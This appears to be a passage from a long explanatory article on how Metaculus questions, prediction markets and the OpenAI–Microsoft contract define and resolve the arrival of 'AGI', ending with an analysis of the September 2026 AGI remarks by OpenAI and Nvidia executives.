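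No developer appears to have published a run of the real game by a current general-purpose model under the 100-hour limit. A model that can master the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 might well manage it. But someone would have to connect the model to the game, count the hours, and show that the model learned by playing and not from one of the many online walkthroughs.

### One system, and who decides

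The four abilities must belong to one "unified" system. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress during the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs behind a single menu. Mollick's tally does not meet it because the tally credits three models with one test each, although a newer model can probably do everything the older ones could.

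The "unified system" clause is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. A developer could fine-tune a single large model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. That model would do all the tasks and could talk about them, even if the extra training had made it worse at everything else. Some people read the clause more strictly. One trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it partly because of this requirement.

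The question resolves if someone demonstrates a qualifying system, or if its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it qualifies. If people dispute this, the question's author and two AI experts of the author's choice vote. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so a vote in 2028 could resolve the question to a date in 2026.

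### The strong question

Seven months after the weak question opened, Barnett (2020) set a harder target in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its four tests are a long Turing test, a set of exams, a set of programming problems and the assembly of a model car. They only have to be possible for "at least some humans". A Manifold market with the same title copies these tests.

The Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio as well as text. The judges are instructed to ask difficult questions and do their best to unmask the machine. A system must pass "reliably", yet a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus' administrators think the test was well designed. There is no pass mark, so they would also have to decide how many judges the system must fool.

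No leading model appears to have taken such a test. It would need judges who can spend hours on it and a developer willing to let its model impersonate a person. Most commercial chatbots are also trained to behave in ways that reveal what they are. For example, a judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon and look for a chatbot's usual polite explanation of why it cannot help. A developer could train a model not to respond this way, but a company that sells assistants has little reason to build one that passes as human.

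Forecasts of long Turing tests also depend heavily on the rules. Another Metaculus question requires all the judges and human participants to be experts on how AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. In October 2025, forecasters' median date was 10 May 2029, which implies only a little over a 50% chance by the end of that year. But in Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, forecasters gave an 85% chance that by the end of 2029 an AI would pass the test set out in a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Either forecasters thought the bet's test was much easier, or the two groups of forecasters disagreed about AI.

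The exams come from a collection of multiple-choice questions that Hendrycks and others published in 2020, covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Manifold's copy of the rules requires an average of 90% and at least 75% in every subject. By March 2026, Metaculus required only the 90% average, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Google had already reported 90.0% for its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023, so a system has probably met the newer version. The older version is harder to meet than it looks, because a low score in one subject is enough to fail. If more than a quarter of the official answers in one subject were wrong, a system that always answered correctly would fail.

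The programming problems come from the APPS benchmark, which sorts them by difficulty. A system must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems on its first submission, and each program must pass every test case. The problems are still available, but researchers have largely moved on to harder ones, and no recent score for a leading model seems to be public. Current models would very likely pass, so there is also little interest in testing them.

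The model car is a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, which a robot has to assemble from instructions written for people. Nobody appears to have tried this. The rules link to an archived copy of the assembly guides and allow an equivalent kit or a "sufficiently similar" demonstration, so the test could still be used if the kit became unavailable. A resolver would then have to decide whether another task, such as assembling a flat-pack wardrobe, is similar enough to assembling a model car with hundreds of small parts.

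The strong question can resolve in three ways, and the earliest one counts. Someone can demonstrate a system that passes all four tests, developers can credibly state that their system would pass, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The weak question uses the vote to settle disputes, but on the strong question it is a separate route, so two committee members could in principle resolve the question without any system being shown to pass the tests.

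The developers' route is close to a declaration criterion, but a company has to vouch for the four abilities, not just announce that its system is AGI. A company might believe it had built AGI without knowing whether the system could assemble a model car.

### The slowest test sets the date

If systems pass the four tests at times T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄, a conjunctive question cannot resolve with a date before

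T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

The actual date may be later, because a single system has to pass all four tests. Passing three of them early does not make T any earlier.

Suppose each of the four tests has a 70% chance of being passed by 2030. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all four are passed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. If the tests are always passed or failed together, the chance is 70%. It could also be zero, because the four 30% chances of failure add up to 120%, so if failures rarely overlap, at least one test could fail in every possible future. So a forecaster can be confident about each test but far from confident about the whole list. If the tests are independent, each needs a chance of about 84% for the list to have a 50% chance.

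How much the test results depend on each other is hard to estimate. Better general models help with all four tests on the weak list, which raises the probability of passing all four towards 70%. But whether anyone takes the time to run an old Atari game properly depends little on how good the models are. The tests on the strong list are even more varied, because a breakthrough in writing code does not improve a robot's dexterity.

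Forecasters also disagree about which test AI will pass last. Mollick and the Operator tester thought only the Atari game remained. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, considers the Turing test the hardest because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who notices a weakness can change their questions to exploit it, while the questions on an SAT paper are fixed. Two people who agree about what AI can do might therefore give quite different dates for the same question, if one expects the Atari game to be the last test passed and the other expects it to be the Turing test.

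### Why the forecast moved later while AI improved

Metaculus combines individual forecasts into a community forecast and reports its median, the date by which the community thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The medians moved as follows:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | – |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | – |
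| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February–March 2026 | Early 2028 | September 2032 |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

Neither median moved steadily. According to Metaculus, the weak median was 2 May 2027 in July 2025, a date three months later than the June median, and it moved slightly earlier by September. At some earlier point it was 18 October 2025, a date that passed without a resolution. The strong median reached October 2033 and then came back. It was 4 April 2030 in February 2025 and 15 April 2030 in early December 2026, according to Metaculus and its page for the strong question. Both questions were open on 26 October 2026.

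The weak median moved about two years further into the future, even though AI systems got much better that year, partly because time passed without a qualifying system. In June 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by 20 November 2025, a 50% chance by 7 February 2027 and a 75% chance by 4 December 2029. If a forecaster with exactly these beliefs saw 20 November pass with no qualifying system and learned nothing else, the first 25% of the probability would be eliminated. The new median would fall in the middle of the remaining 75%, at the date where the old forecast reached 62.5%.

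Half the probability between February 2027 and December 2029 falls before that point. If that probability were spread evenly over the period, the new median would be July 2028. It would be somewhat earlier if, as is likely, more of the probability lay near the beginning. The actual median in February 2026 was early 2028, which the passage of time is enough to explain, even if forecasters did not become pessimistic about AI.

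By the same arithmetic, another eight months without a resolution, from February to October 2026, should have pushed the median later again. Instead, it moved earlier, to 3 September 2027. Forecasters must have come to think that the remaining tests were closer to being passed, or that a resolver would be more lenient.

The October 2026 forecast placed a quarter of its probability before 23 September 2026, a date already more than a month in the past. This can make sense because the question resolves to the day on which someone first described the qualifying system. Some forecasters may have thought that such a system already existed and only the ruling was missing. Others may not have updated an old forecast, and the community figure does not distinguish between the two groups.

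Some of the movement may be unrelated to the four tests. Metaculus invites users to list and vote on "key factors" that would bring an event forward or delay it. In late October 2025, the ones listed first for Anthony's question included a Chinese war over Taiwan, delays in connecting data centres to the grid, and long-term contracts for computing power. None concerned the SAT, Winograd schemas, a Turing test or an Atari game. These factors could affect AI progress in general, but they have very little effect on whether anyone tests a system on Montezuma's Revenge under the conditions the question requires.

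This is only weak evidence about how people forecast, since few users vote on the factors and careful forecasters may not bother. But even people who follow the question closely can get the rules wrong. The Operator tester, who tried to satisfy the Atari criterion, listed a two-hour Turing test among the weak question's conditions, although the two-hour requirement is in the strong question. If many forecasters answer from a general feeling about AGI, the median partly reflects that feeling rather than a forecast of the event described in the rules.

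### How lists of tests fail

Chollet's objection that a high score may reflect preparation applies to any list of tests that developers can read in advance. Excluding SAT papers was an attempt to prevent such preparation, but outsiders cannot check whether a developer has complied. The strong question has no such protection, so a company that wanted publicity could train a robot on one Ferrari kit for months, or train a model on the published exam questions.

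Some tests on a list also become outdated sooner than others. AI systems reach top scores on the convenient ones, which are usually easy to run and score automatically, and researchers then replace them with harder tests. After a few years, the few tests left on the list are those that need robots, expert judges or a reconstructed contest. The contest used for the weak question's Turing test is no longer held, and researchers lost much of their interest in the question's Atari game once they had moved to newer problems. A question can therefore stay open long after most people would expect a yes, because nobody has a reason to run the remaining tests. A credible statement from a developer would remove the need for a test, but developers have little to gain from making one about a list that someone else wrote in 2020.

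A system might also pass every test and still not seem to be AGI. The tasks on both lists are fairly short. A system could pass an exam, hold a two-hour conversation and assemble a model car, yet be unable to run a three-month project without losing track of it. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on this possibility. When the Metaculus question resolves, the market will resolve "yes" if its creator finds it absurd to call the system that passed AGI, and "no" if the creator is comfortable with the name. As a rough guide, the creator will consider whether the system has a fundamental limitation that would prevent it from running a company, developing medicines, going to the moon or fighting a war.

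In April 2026, the price implied a 76% chance that the strong question was too weak, but only seven people had traded, with play money, so the number means little. The market's design is more interesting because it used a recognition criterion to judge whether a list of capabilities had captured AGI. The creator had to rely on personal judgement, with a poll of a couple of AI safety researchers for uncertain cases.

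Others think the lists are too strict. Matuschak, a designer and researcher of tools for learning, called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did most short intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated teenager. Matuschak thought a specially fine-tuned GPT-4 could pass the weak question's first three tests, and that the strong list seemed closer to a weak superintelligence than to AGI. A person who can average 90% across 57 academic subjects, program well and assemble an intricate model would be unusual. If Matuschak is right, the strong question could resolve years after AGI has arrived. For example, a system that did all the world's office work but could not control a robot arm would not satisfy it.

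### What the lists get right

The best defence of these questions is that their rules were public before anyone knew how AI would develop. Someone who thinks the model car is a silly test for AGI can say so, decline to forecast, or give a later date because of it. Once a system has passed, critics cannot add another requirement, such as writing a great novel. Without fixed rules, supporters and sceptics could each wait for the result and then choose the definition that suited them.

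The defence holds even if the list is not a good definition of AGI, as long as forecasters are predicting the same event and can learn from the result. Mollick's claim about the weak question was hasty, but it was useful because it replaced a vague argument about whether AI was "general" with four specific claims. Anyone could then object that GPT-3 had not reached 90% or that nobody had counted the SAT papers. People who disagree about AGI can still mostly agree on whether such objections are correct.

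But rules can only do this if they stay fixed and leave little to the resolver's judgment. Both questions rely on phrases such as "reliably", "credible" and "sufficiently similar", and on experts whom one person selects. The strong question's rules have also changed. Forecasters who entered dates under the 75% floor were predicting a harder event than the one in the newer rules, and their forecasts remain in the record. Manifold's market is meant to resolve by the same criteria as Metaculus, but its page has the older text. If a system met the other three tests, averaged 91% on the exams and got 70% in one subject, traders on that market could reasonably argue for either answer.

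## Definitions by recognition: who has to say that AGI has arrived

A question with a recognition criterion resolves once the resolver confirms that certain people have said AGI exists, so it doesn't require tests involving an old Atari game or a model car. The question writer still has to choose these people and decide which words count, and these choices differ considerably between markets.

### The developer's word

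A market on Kalshi has the shortest rule. It resolves to yes if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has "attained AGI", and OpenAI is the only source for checking this. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page in a cryptocurrency wallet, gives no further conditions. A press release saying that OpenAI had attained AGI would clearly count, but the resolver would have to decide whether a remark on a podcast did.

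Polymarket, a prediction market that takes bets in cryptocurrency, has a similar question with a deadline at the end of 2026. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces the rule. The question resolves yes once OpenAI announces that it has created an AGI, and an announcement by any one "official representative of the company" is enough. The chief executive presumably qualifies and a junior engineer presumably does not, but the resolver has to decide about anyone in between.

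Kalshi also has a market on whether any company will announce AGI, with a much more careful rule. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Descriptions of "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" systems do not count, and neither does progress "toward AGI". A company that says "we have developed an AGI-level system" therefore does not resolve the market, even if it means the same thing as "we have developed AGI". The rule is well drafted because resolvers can compare the wording of a sentence far more easily than they can examine a system, though it may seem absurd to someone who wants to know what AI can do.

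Any publicly traded company qualifies. A private company qualifies if its existence is verifiable and at least two of the listed news organisations have covered its finances or profile. This should exclude shell companies set up to win a bet, but it includes many firms that have never trained a large model.

A list of tests has to wait for the slowest test, whereas the any-company market needs only the first announcement. If companies 1 to n would announce AGI at times A₁ to Aₙ, the market resolves at

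A = min(A₁, …, Aₙ)

and the company with the loosest standards may well set the date. Suppose thirty companies each have only a 3% chance of declaring AGI before the deadline. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Companies influence one another, so the real figure would probably be lower, but the effect is large enough to show up in prices. In April 2026, Kalshi traders gave OpenAI a 44% chance of announcing AGI before 2030. In June, they gave a 71% chance that some company would do so by the same date. Two months of AI progress separate these prices, so the difference does not come only from the rules.

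A few people inside a company can also know the answer to such a question before anyone else, because they choose it. For example, an executive who decides whether to put "AGI" in a press release has a decisive advantage over every forecaster. Kalshi bars people with material non-public information from trading on the any-company market, and The Information has described companies scrambling to stop employees from betting on what they learn at work.

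None of these rules requires the company to explain what it means by AGI. OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and The Decoder quotes them as planning to "define what that means" at that point. A company could put off defining AGI in the same way. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that the head of Nvidia and OpenAI's president gave no definition or test when they spoke in September 2026 of AGI having arrived.

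### The press, and a vote by token holders

Polymarket's rule uses official information from OpenAI as its primary source, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". Journalists only have to establish whether OpenAI made an announcement, not whether the announcement is true. A stricter press criterion would require newspapers to call some system AGI in their own voice. Careful newspapers would avoid this for a long time by writing "OpenAI says".

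Even whether a company has announced AGI can be hard to settle. Suppose OpenAI publishes a paper about a system that "meets the definition in our charter". Newspapers report that OpenAI claims to have built AGI, and a spokesperson then denies that the company has announced this. The market's rule does not specify whether the official denial or the press coverage takes priority, which outlets are credible, or how many of them make a consensus. ClearMarket, which grades the rules of prediction markets for clarity, gave this one a C because it relies on several sources and has no tie-break. The market stood at 12% on 3 June 2026, with only about $78,000 traded.

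When traders disagree about a ruling, Polymarket does not decide the matter itself. It uses a system called the Optimistic Oracle, run by a cryptocurrency project named UMA. The process has several steps:

1. Someone on an approved list proposes an answer and puts up a bond.
2. Anyone can dispute the answer within a short period, usually two hours, by putting up a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer stands.
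3. After a first dispute, the system normally asks for a new proposal.
4. If someone disputes that one too, the holders of UMA's tokens vote on the answer, and the losing side of the dispute forfeits its bond.

The voters do not have to know anything about AI. Their votes count in proportion to the tokens they have committed, so a few large holders can outweigh many small ones. Voters who choose a losing answer lose a little of their holding. This penalty should make people vote carefully, but it also gives them a reason to vote for whatever they expect others to choose. On the AGI market, a voter would be predicting how other voters will interpret press reports about what a company meant by a word.

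In 2025, Polymarket traders bet heavily on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. The resolution rule relied on a consensus of credible reporting. Zelensky went to a NATO summit in June in a black jacket and trousers that several news outlets called a suit, but the token holders settled on no. Everyone could see the photographs, so the dispute was almost entirely about what counts as a suit, a term much easier to define than AGI.

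### Agreement among experts

A question writer who distrusts both companies and newspapers can turn to experts in the technology. Manifold had a market on whether "weak AGI" would arrive by the end of 2025, which used the Metaculus question with an added condition. It would resolve to yes if such a system existed "and is agreed upon by industry experts".

Traders asked what this meant. The creator, Victor Li, replied that the market would resolve to yes if Li believed that a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. Li admitted that such a majority was "a vague measure" and promised to use common sense. One trader then asked about a system that definitely could not beat Montezuma's Revenge but that experts called weak AGI anyway. Li's clarifications do not settle that case, because they leave unclear whether experts should judge a system by the Metaculus tests or by their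 own standards.

Li also explained a personal bet on "no" in the market. Li more or less expected weak AGI to arrive in time, but doubted that the experts would recognise it as such. The bet was sensible, but anyone who read it as scepticism about AI would have been mistaken.

Another trader refused to bet, arguing that industry experts are biased in favour of their products: "It's like asking the car salesmen how good the car is." This objection has some merit, although academics who have staked their reputations on AGI being far away are biased too. The larger problem is probably that nobody had specified whose opinions would count. An expert criterion needs a list of people or a way of drawing one up, a fixed question to ask them, and the share who must say yes. Without these, the creator has to form an impression of what experts think, and the outcome may depend on what the creator happens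 to read.

### The question's author

On Manifold, a market's creator normally resolves it, so most of the site's other criteria ultimately depend on the creator's judgement. Traders can cope with a loose description as long as they can ask the creator what it means.

*Will we get AGI before 2026?* is one of a long series of Manifold markets by RemNi, with deadlines that run to 2048. The description defines AGI as AI that can learn and apply its intelligence to many kinds of problem, "much like a human being". It mentions learning quickly and from experience, and it requires somebody to create such a system and announce it publicly. This market alone had hundreds of thousands in play money on it when RemNi deleted the account, which left no creator to clarify terms such as "quickly".

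A Manifold moderator with the username dreev asked the traders what to do. The moderator first suggested copying another market, the one behind the AGI countdown clock on Manifold's website, which requires an AI to pass a long Turing test with judges who try hard to expose it. Several traders objected. One had put money into the market because its wording did not seem to depend on a Turing test. Another argued that expert judges now know so much about the weaknesses of AI that they would ask trick questions, which many people would fail as well. A third expected the first AGI to come from a large company that trains its models not to deceive, in which case a market that relied on a test of deception would resolve a year or two late. The moderator answered that a system short of real AGI was unlikely to survive hours of questioning by an AI expert.

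The alternative was the drop-in remote worker, an idea the moderator took from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Some traders were content with it, but one thought it weaker than RemNi's description, because an AI might replace a programmer on one code base without being able to learn from experience. Another replied that doing most remote jobs would very likely require that ability. They agreed that the share of remote work an AI could do might be a better measure, but noticed that it would be hard to judge.

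Other traders wanted no change because they thought the description was already clear. One assumed that the market would resolve to yes only when AGI was obvious to the "man-in-the-street", which is another recognition criterion, with the general public as the judge. Annulling the markets would have ended the argument but also taken back profits that traders had already made, and the moderator agreed that this was worth avoiding.

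The moderator disclosed a stake in the choice, having bet heavily on no. The remote-worker rule seemed harder to satisfy than the other, so choosing it would have favoured those bets. The market for the 2026 deadline stood at 1.1%, so the choice mattered little there, but any ruling would also apply to the later markets in the series.

Dreev has also created a Manifold market on the year AGI will arrive, which deliberately leaves room for the author's judgement. In the description, dreev promises to follow "the spirit of the question" so that the market does not resolve on a technicality. A system would have to be capable of passing a long, adversarial Turing test, but that would not be enough, because it might still lose coherence after a couple of hours. A system that was both slower and more expensive than a human employee would not count. A developer's announcement would not be enough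 either, because dreev intends to "err on the side of disbelieving".

One commenter posted six criteria that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 had drafted, including a 90% success rate on assigned tasks. Dreev wondered whether they could avoid so much detail by asking if employers generally prefer AI to people for remote jobs. This is still a form of recognition, but it depends on employers' hiring decisions rather than on what they call the system, so it would be harder to satisfy with a press release.

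Dreev also trades in this market, and has promised to explain the eventual ruling, listen to objections and hand the decision to someone else if necessary. The early description also asked people not to trade until they had raised their questions and the rules were complete. Most market authors offer fewer safeguards. Even so, traders have to forecast both AI and dreev's future opinion, and they may know much more about one than the other.

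### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

The recognition criterion with the most money at stake was in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to raise money by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The deal would not cover AGI, so Microsoft needed to know when OpenAI's technology stopped being "pre-AGI".

The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Its definition of AGI was practically the one in OpenAI's charter, according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), which copies an item from The Verge. This was nominally a capability criterion, but somebody had to decide when a system outperformed people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said its nonprofit board would decide, and the board had six members when VentureBeat described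 the arrangement. When one interested party applies a capability criterion, it works much like a declaration criterion.

In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, the companies reportedly added a definition of "Sufficient AGI". The Decoder reports that Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits to which investors were entitled. Microsoft's share of those profits was $92 billion at the time. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that puts the total for the earliest investors at about $100 billion.

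The wording that Willison quotes requires only systems with "the ability to generate" the profits, so OpenAI could have met the condition while it was still losing money. The common shorthand, "AGI means $100 billion in profit", omits this distinction. Somebody would have had to forecast what a system would earn, and Microsoft had to approve the forecasting method, which gave it some protection against an overly optimistic forecast from OpenAI.

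The reports also differ about how the profit figure fitted into the contract. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition to the charter's definition, in which case a system would have had to satisfy both. The phrase "sufficient AGI" sounds more like a separate way to trigger the clause, which would have made it easier to trigger. The companies' public announcements about their partnership in 2025 and 2026 do not mention a profit figure, so this account of it relies on press reports of private documents.

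Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration. Windows Central relayed a report that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent that outperformed advanced human programmers. Microsoft could have sued for bad faith, but a lawsuit might have taken years. Some Microsoft executives had reportedly been sceptical of the AGI clause from the start and accepted it because the company was behind in AI.

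On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, so Microsoft had much less to lose from a declaration than before.

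Under the published terms, the panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but it could not act if OpenAI made no declaration. The companies may not have considered this a problem, since OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI. They did not announce who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members, how it would vote or which definition it would apply. A Reuters commentary, *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, called a contractual dispute almost inevitable, given how opaque the agreement was and how much money was at stake.

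The dispute never arose. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced an amended agreement that does not mention AGI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, but these payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

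Neither company explicitly announced that the AGI clause was gone. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) inferred it from the phrase about technology progress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later largely confirmed it by telling reporters that the term AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

The two companies had excellent lawyers, billions of dollars at stake, a definition of AGI and an agreed panel, and they still preferred a fixed date. They gave greater predictability as a reason for the change. This is weaker evidence that AGI is too vague to put in a contract, because the companies were also renegotiating other terms, including OpenAI's freedom to sell its products through other cloud providers, and a fixed date is a simpler way to end a payment than almost any event.

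### The case for recognition

The best reason to use a recognition criterion, despite these problems, is that people who write tests in advance keep getting them wrong. Dreev points out in the market description that people once presumed an AI would need general intelligence to play chess like a grandmaster, and that AI has since learned to explain jokes and solve research-level mathematics problems. Each of these would have looked like a reasonable test, but a question that relied on it would have resolved while most people still thought AGI had not arrived. People judging at the time can take into account what the question's writer didn't foresee.

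Definitions based on recognition also age better than capability tests. The Loebner Prize has ended, the SAT has changed, and hardly anyone still uses Montezuma's Revenge as a benchmark, but experts and newspapers will presumably still exist in 2040. This advantage is smaller for a question about one company, which may merge, change its name or go bankrupt before the deadline.

It is also harder to train a system for expert judgement than for a test. A developer can train a robot repeatedly on one model car, but can't prepare a system in this way for what most experts will find convincing in 2032. The developer can try to persuade the experts instead, which is one objection to relying on consensus.

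Economists date recessions in a similar way. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, decides when a recession in the United States began, usually months afterwards and without a fixed formula. Forecasters can accept this because the committee is a standing body with publicly named members and a long record. An AGI question could use the same method, but it would first need a committee that people trusted as much.

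Sometimes recognition is also the event that matters. While the October 2025 agreement was in force, a declaration of AGI verified by the panel would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments, even if others disagreed with the panel. An investor who wanted to know when the payments would stop needed a forecast of that declaration, and a forecast of Atari scores would have been of little use. A government that wants to prepare for public alarm may also need to forecast recognition, since people will react to the news that AGI has arrived even if the news is wrong.

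### What a declaration question predicts

A question about one developer's announcement gives up much of this flexibility, but it can be very easy to resolve because it doesn't require a capability test or a panel. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and made no such claim, so the question, which had 121 forecasters, resolved to no.

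The question was easier to resolve because OpenAI did not come close to making the claim. A partial claim from a senior executive would have been much harder to judge under the question's wording. Still, the question named the speaker and the model and covered a short period, so there was little to dispute.

The trouble is that such a question forecasts what a company will say, and a company can announce AGI without having it or have it without announcing it. For a forecaster with some definition of AGI in mind, the probability of an announcement is

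P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI)

Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a company will have AGI by the deadline. The company would announce AGI with 60% probability if it had it and 10% probability if it did not. The chance of an announcement is then 12% + 8%, or 20%, which happens to equal the chance of AGI. But two in five announcements would be false, and the question would resolve to no in two fifths of the cases where the company had AGI.

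The result also depends on what the company stands to gain. If a contract rewards a declaration, the chance of a false one might rise from 10% to 20%, which would raise the chance of an announcement from 20% to 28% even if AI capabilities did not change. The removal of the AGI clause in April 2026 should have had the opposite effect on markets about OpenAI, but this is hard to see in the prices. The market probability of an announcement before 2027 was 15% on Kalshi in April and 12% on Polymarket in June. The shorter time left or the different rules could easily explain this small difference.

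Markets on announcements and markets on AGI itself can therefore give very different impressions without contradicting each other. The Information found that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. A trader could agree with both forecasts and expect a company to announce AGI years before its systems qualify.

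## The AGI announcements of September 2026, read against the rules

In September 2026, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive both said publicly, more or less, that AGI had arrived. Prediction markets already had rules for such announcements. The remarks are a good test of those rules because they are vaguer than the statements rule-writers tend to imagine.

### What Altman and Brockman said

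OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Shortly beforehand, Sam Altman had discussed AGI in a podcast interview, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, an article in the Australian technology magazine Information Age, quotes him calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He still thought it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". When the interviewer asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, Altman answered, "I don't think it matters". He said people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they had reached AGI.

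Altman was less dismissive at a preview of Astra for important customers. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", and added, "That's a very AGI-like thing."

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further when he briefed reporters on the launch. Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, that he thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI. He had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. He predicted that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and said "it might be about this model". He ended the briefing with the words that Axios quoted in its headline, *"Welcome to the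 AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. In The New Stack's account, which Siegler quotes, Brockman did not say yes. He replied that no contract depended on the term any more and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

The end of the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft removed a financial reason to declare AGI, but also a reason for executives to be careful. Under the old contract, a president who told reporters that AGI had arrived might have started a legal dispute. By September the same remark carried much less risk. Some risk may have remained, since ThePrint, an Indian news site, describes the charter's definition of AGI as written into OpenAI's agreements with both Microsoft and Amazon. The description looks out of date for Microsoft, but if it is right about Amazon,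 Brockman's answer was too sweeping.

### Where "we're there" comes from

The strongest words attributed to Brockman are "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on AGI, quotes this sentence and cites an interview with Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business. But the sentence is not in the transcript of Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

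Brockman recorded that interview before the launch, and he was more tentative about AGI in it. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and recalled that OpenAI had once expected a point in time that everyone would agree on. Near the end he said, "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now". He then predicted that a model would "cross most people's AGI threshold", but left open whether it would be the previous model, Astra or the next one. The closest he came to "we're there" was "we are clearly there now", in an answer about whether AI models had become good enough at cybersecurity to be worth using for defence.

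The quoted sentence seems to come from the press briefing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* includes it among Brockman's remarks at the launch. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) relays a shorter version from the Washington Post, "I think we're there", and Brockman's remark that he would leave it "up to the reader to decide". So he very probably did say it, and the AGI Society attached the wrong link.

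The mistake matters because a resolver who followed the link would find a weaker claim. The difference between the two versions also matters, because "for me personally" marks an opinion as private, while "I think we're there", said by a president presenting his company's product, could be taken as the company's view. Two careful resolvers who read different newspapers could therefore start from different evidence.

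### Huang's declaration and the critics' replies

On 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X that "AGI has arrived". This was his second such declaration of the year, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out. In March he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call in August, he described AGI as a senseless milestone because it had already arrived for certain tasks.

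Huang has an obvious financial interest, which gives his opinion less weight but does not make it wrong. He noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that another 400,000 would soon be running.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, answered Huang with a capability criterion. According to the AGI Society, he pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed, and a system would have to complete at least eight of them.

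Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, told Information Age he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched all human mental abilities. He expected people to discover trivial tasks that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. He agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term, but thought OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

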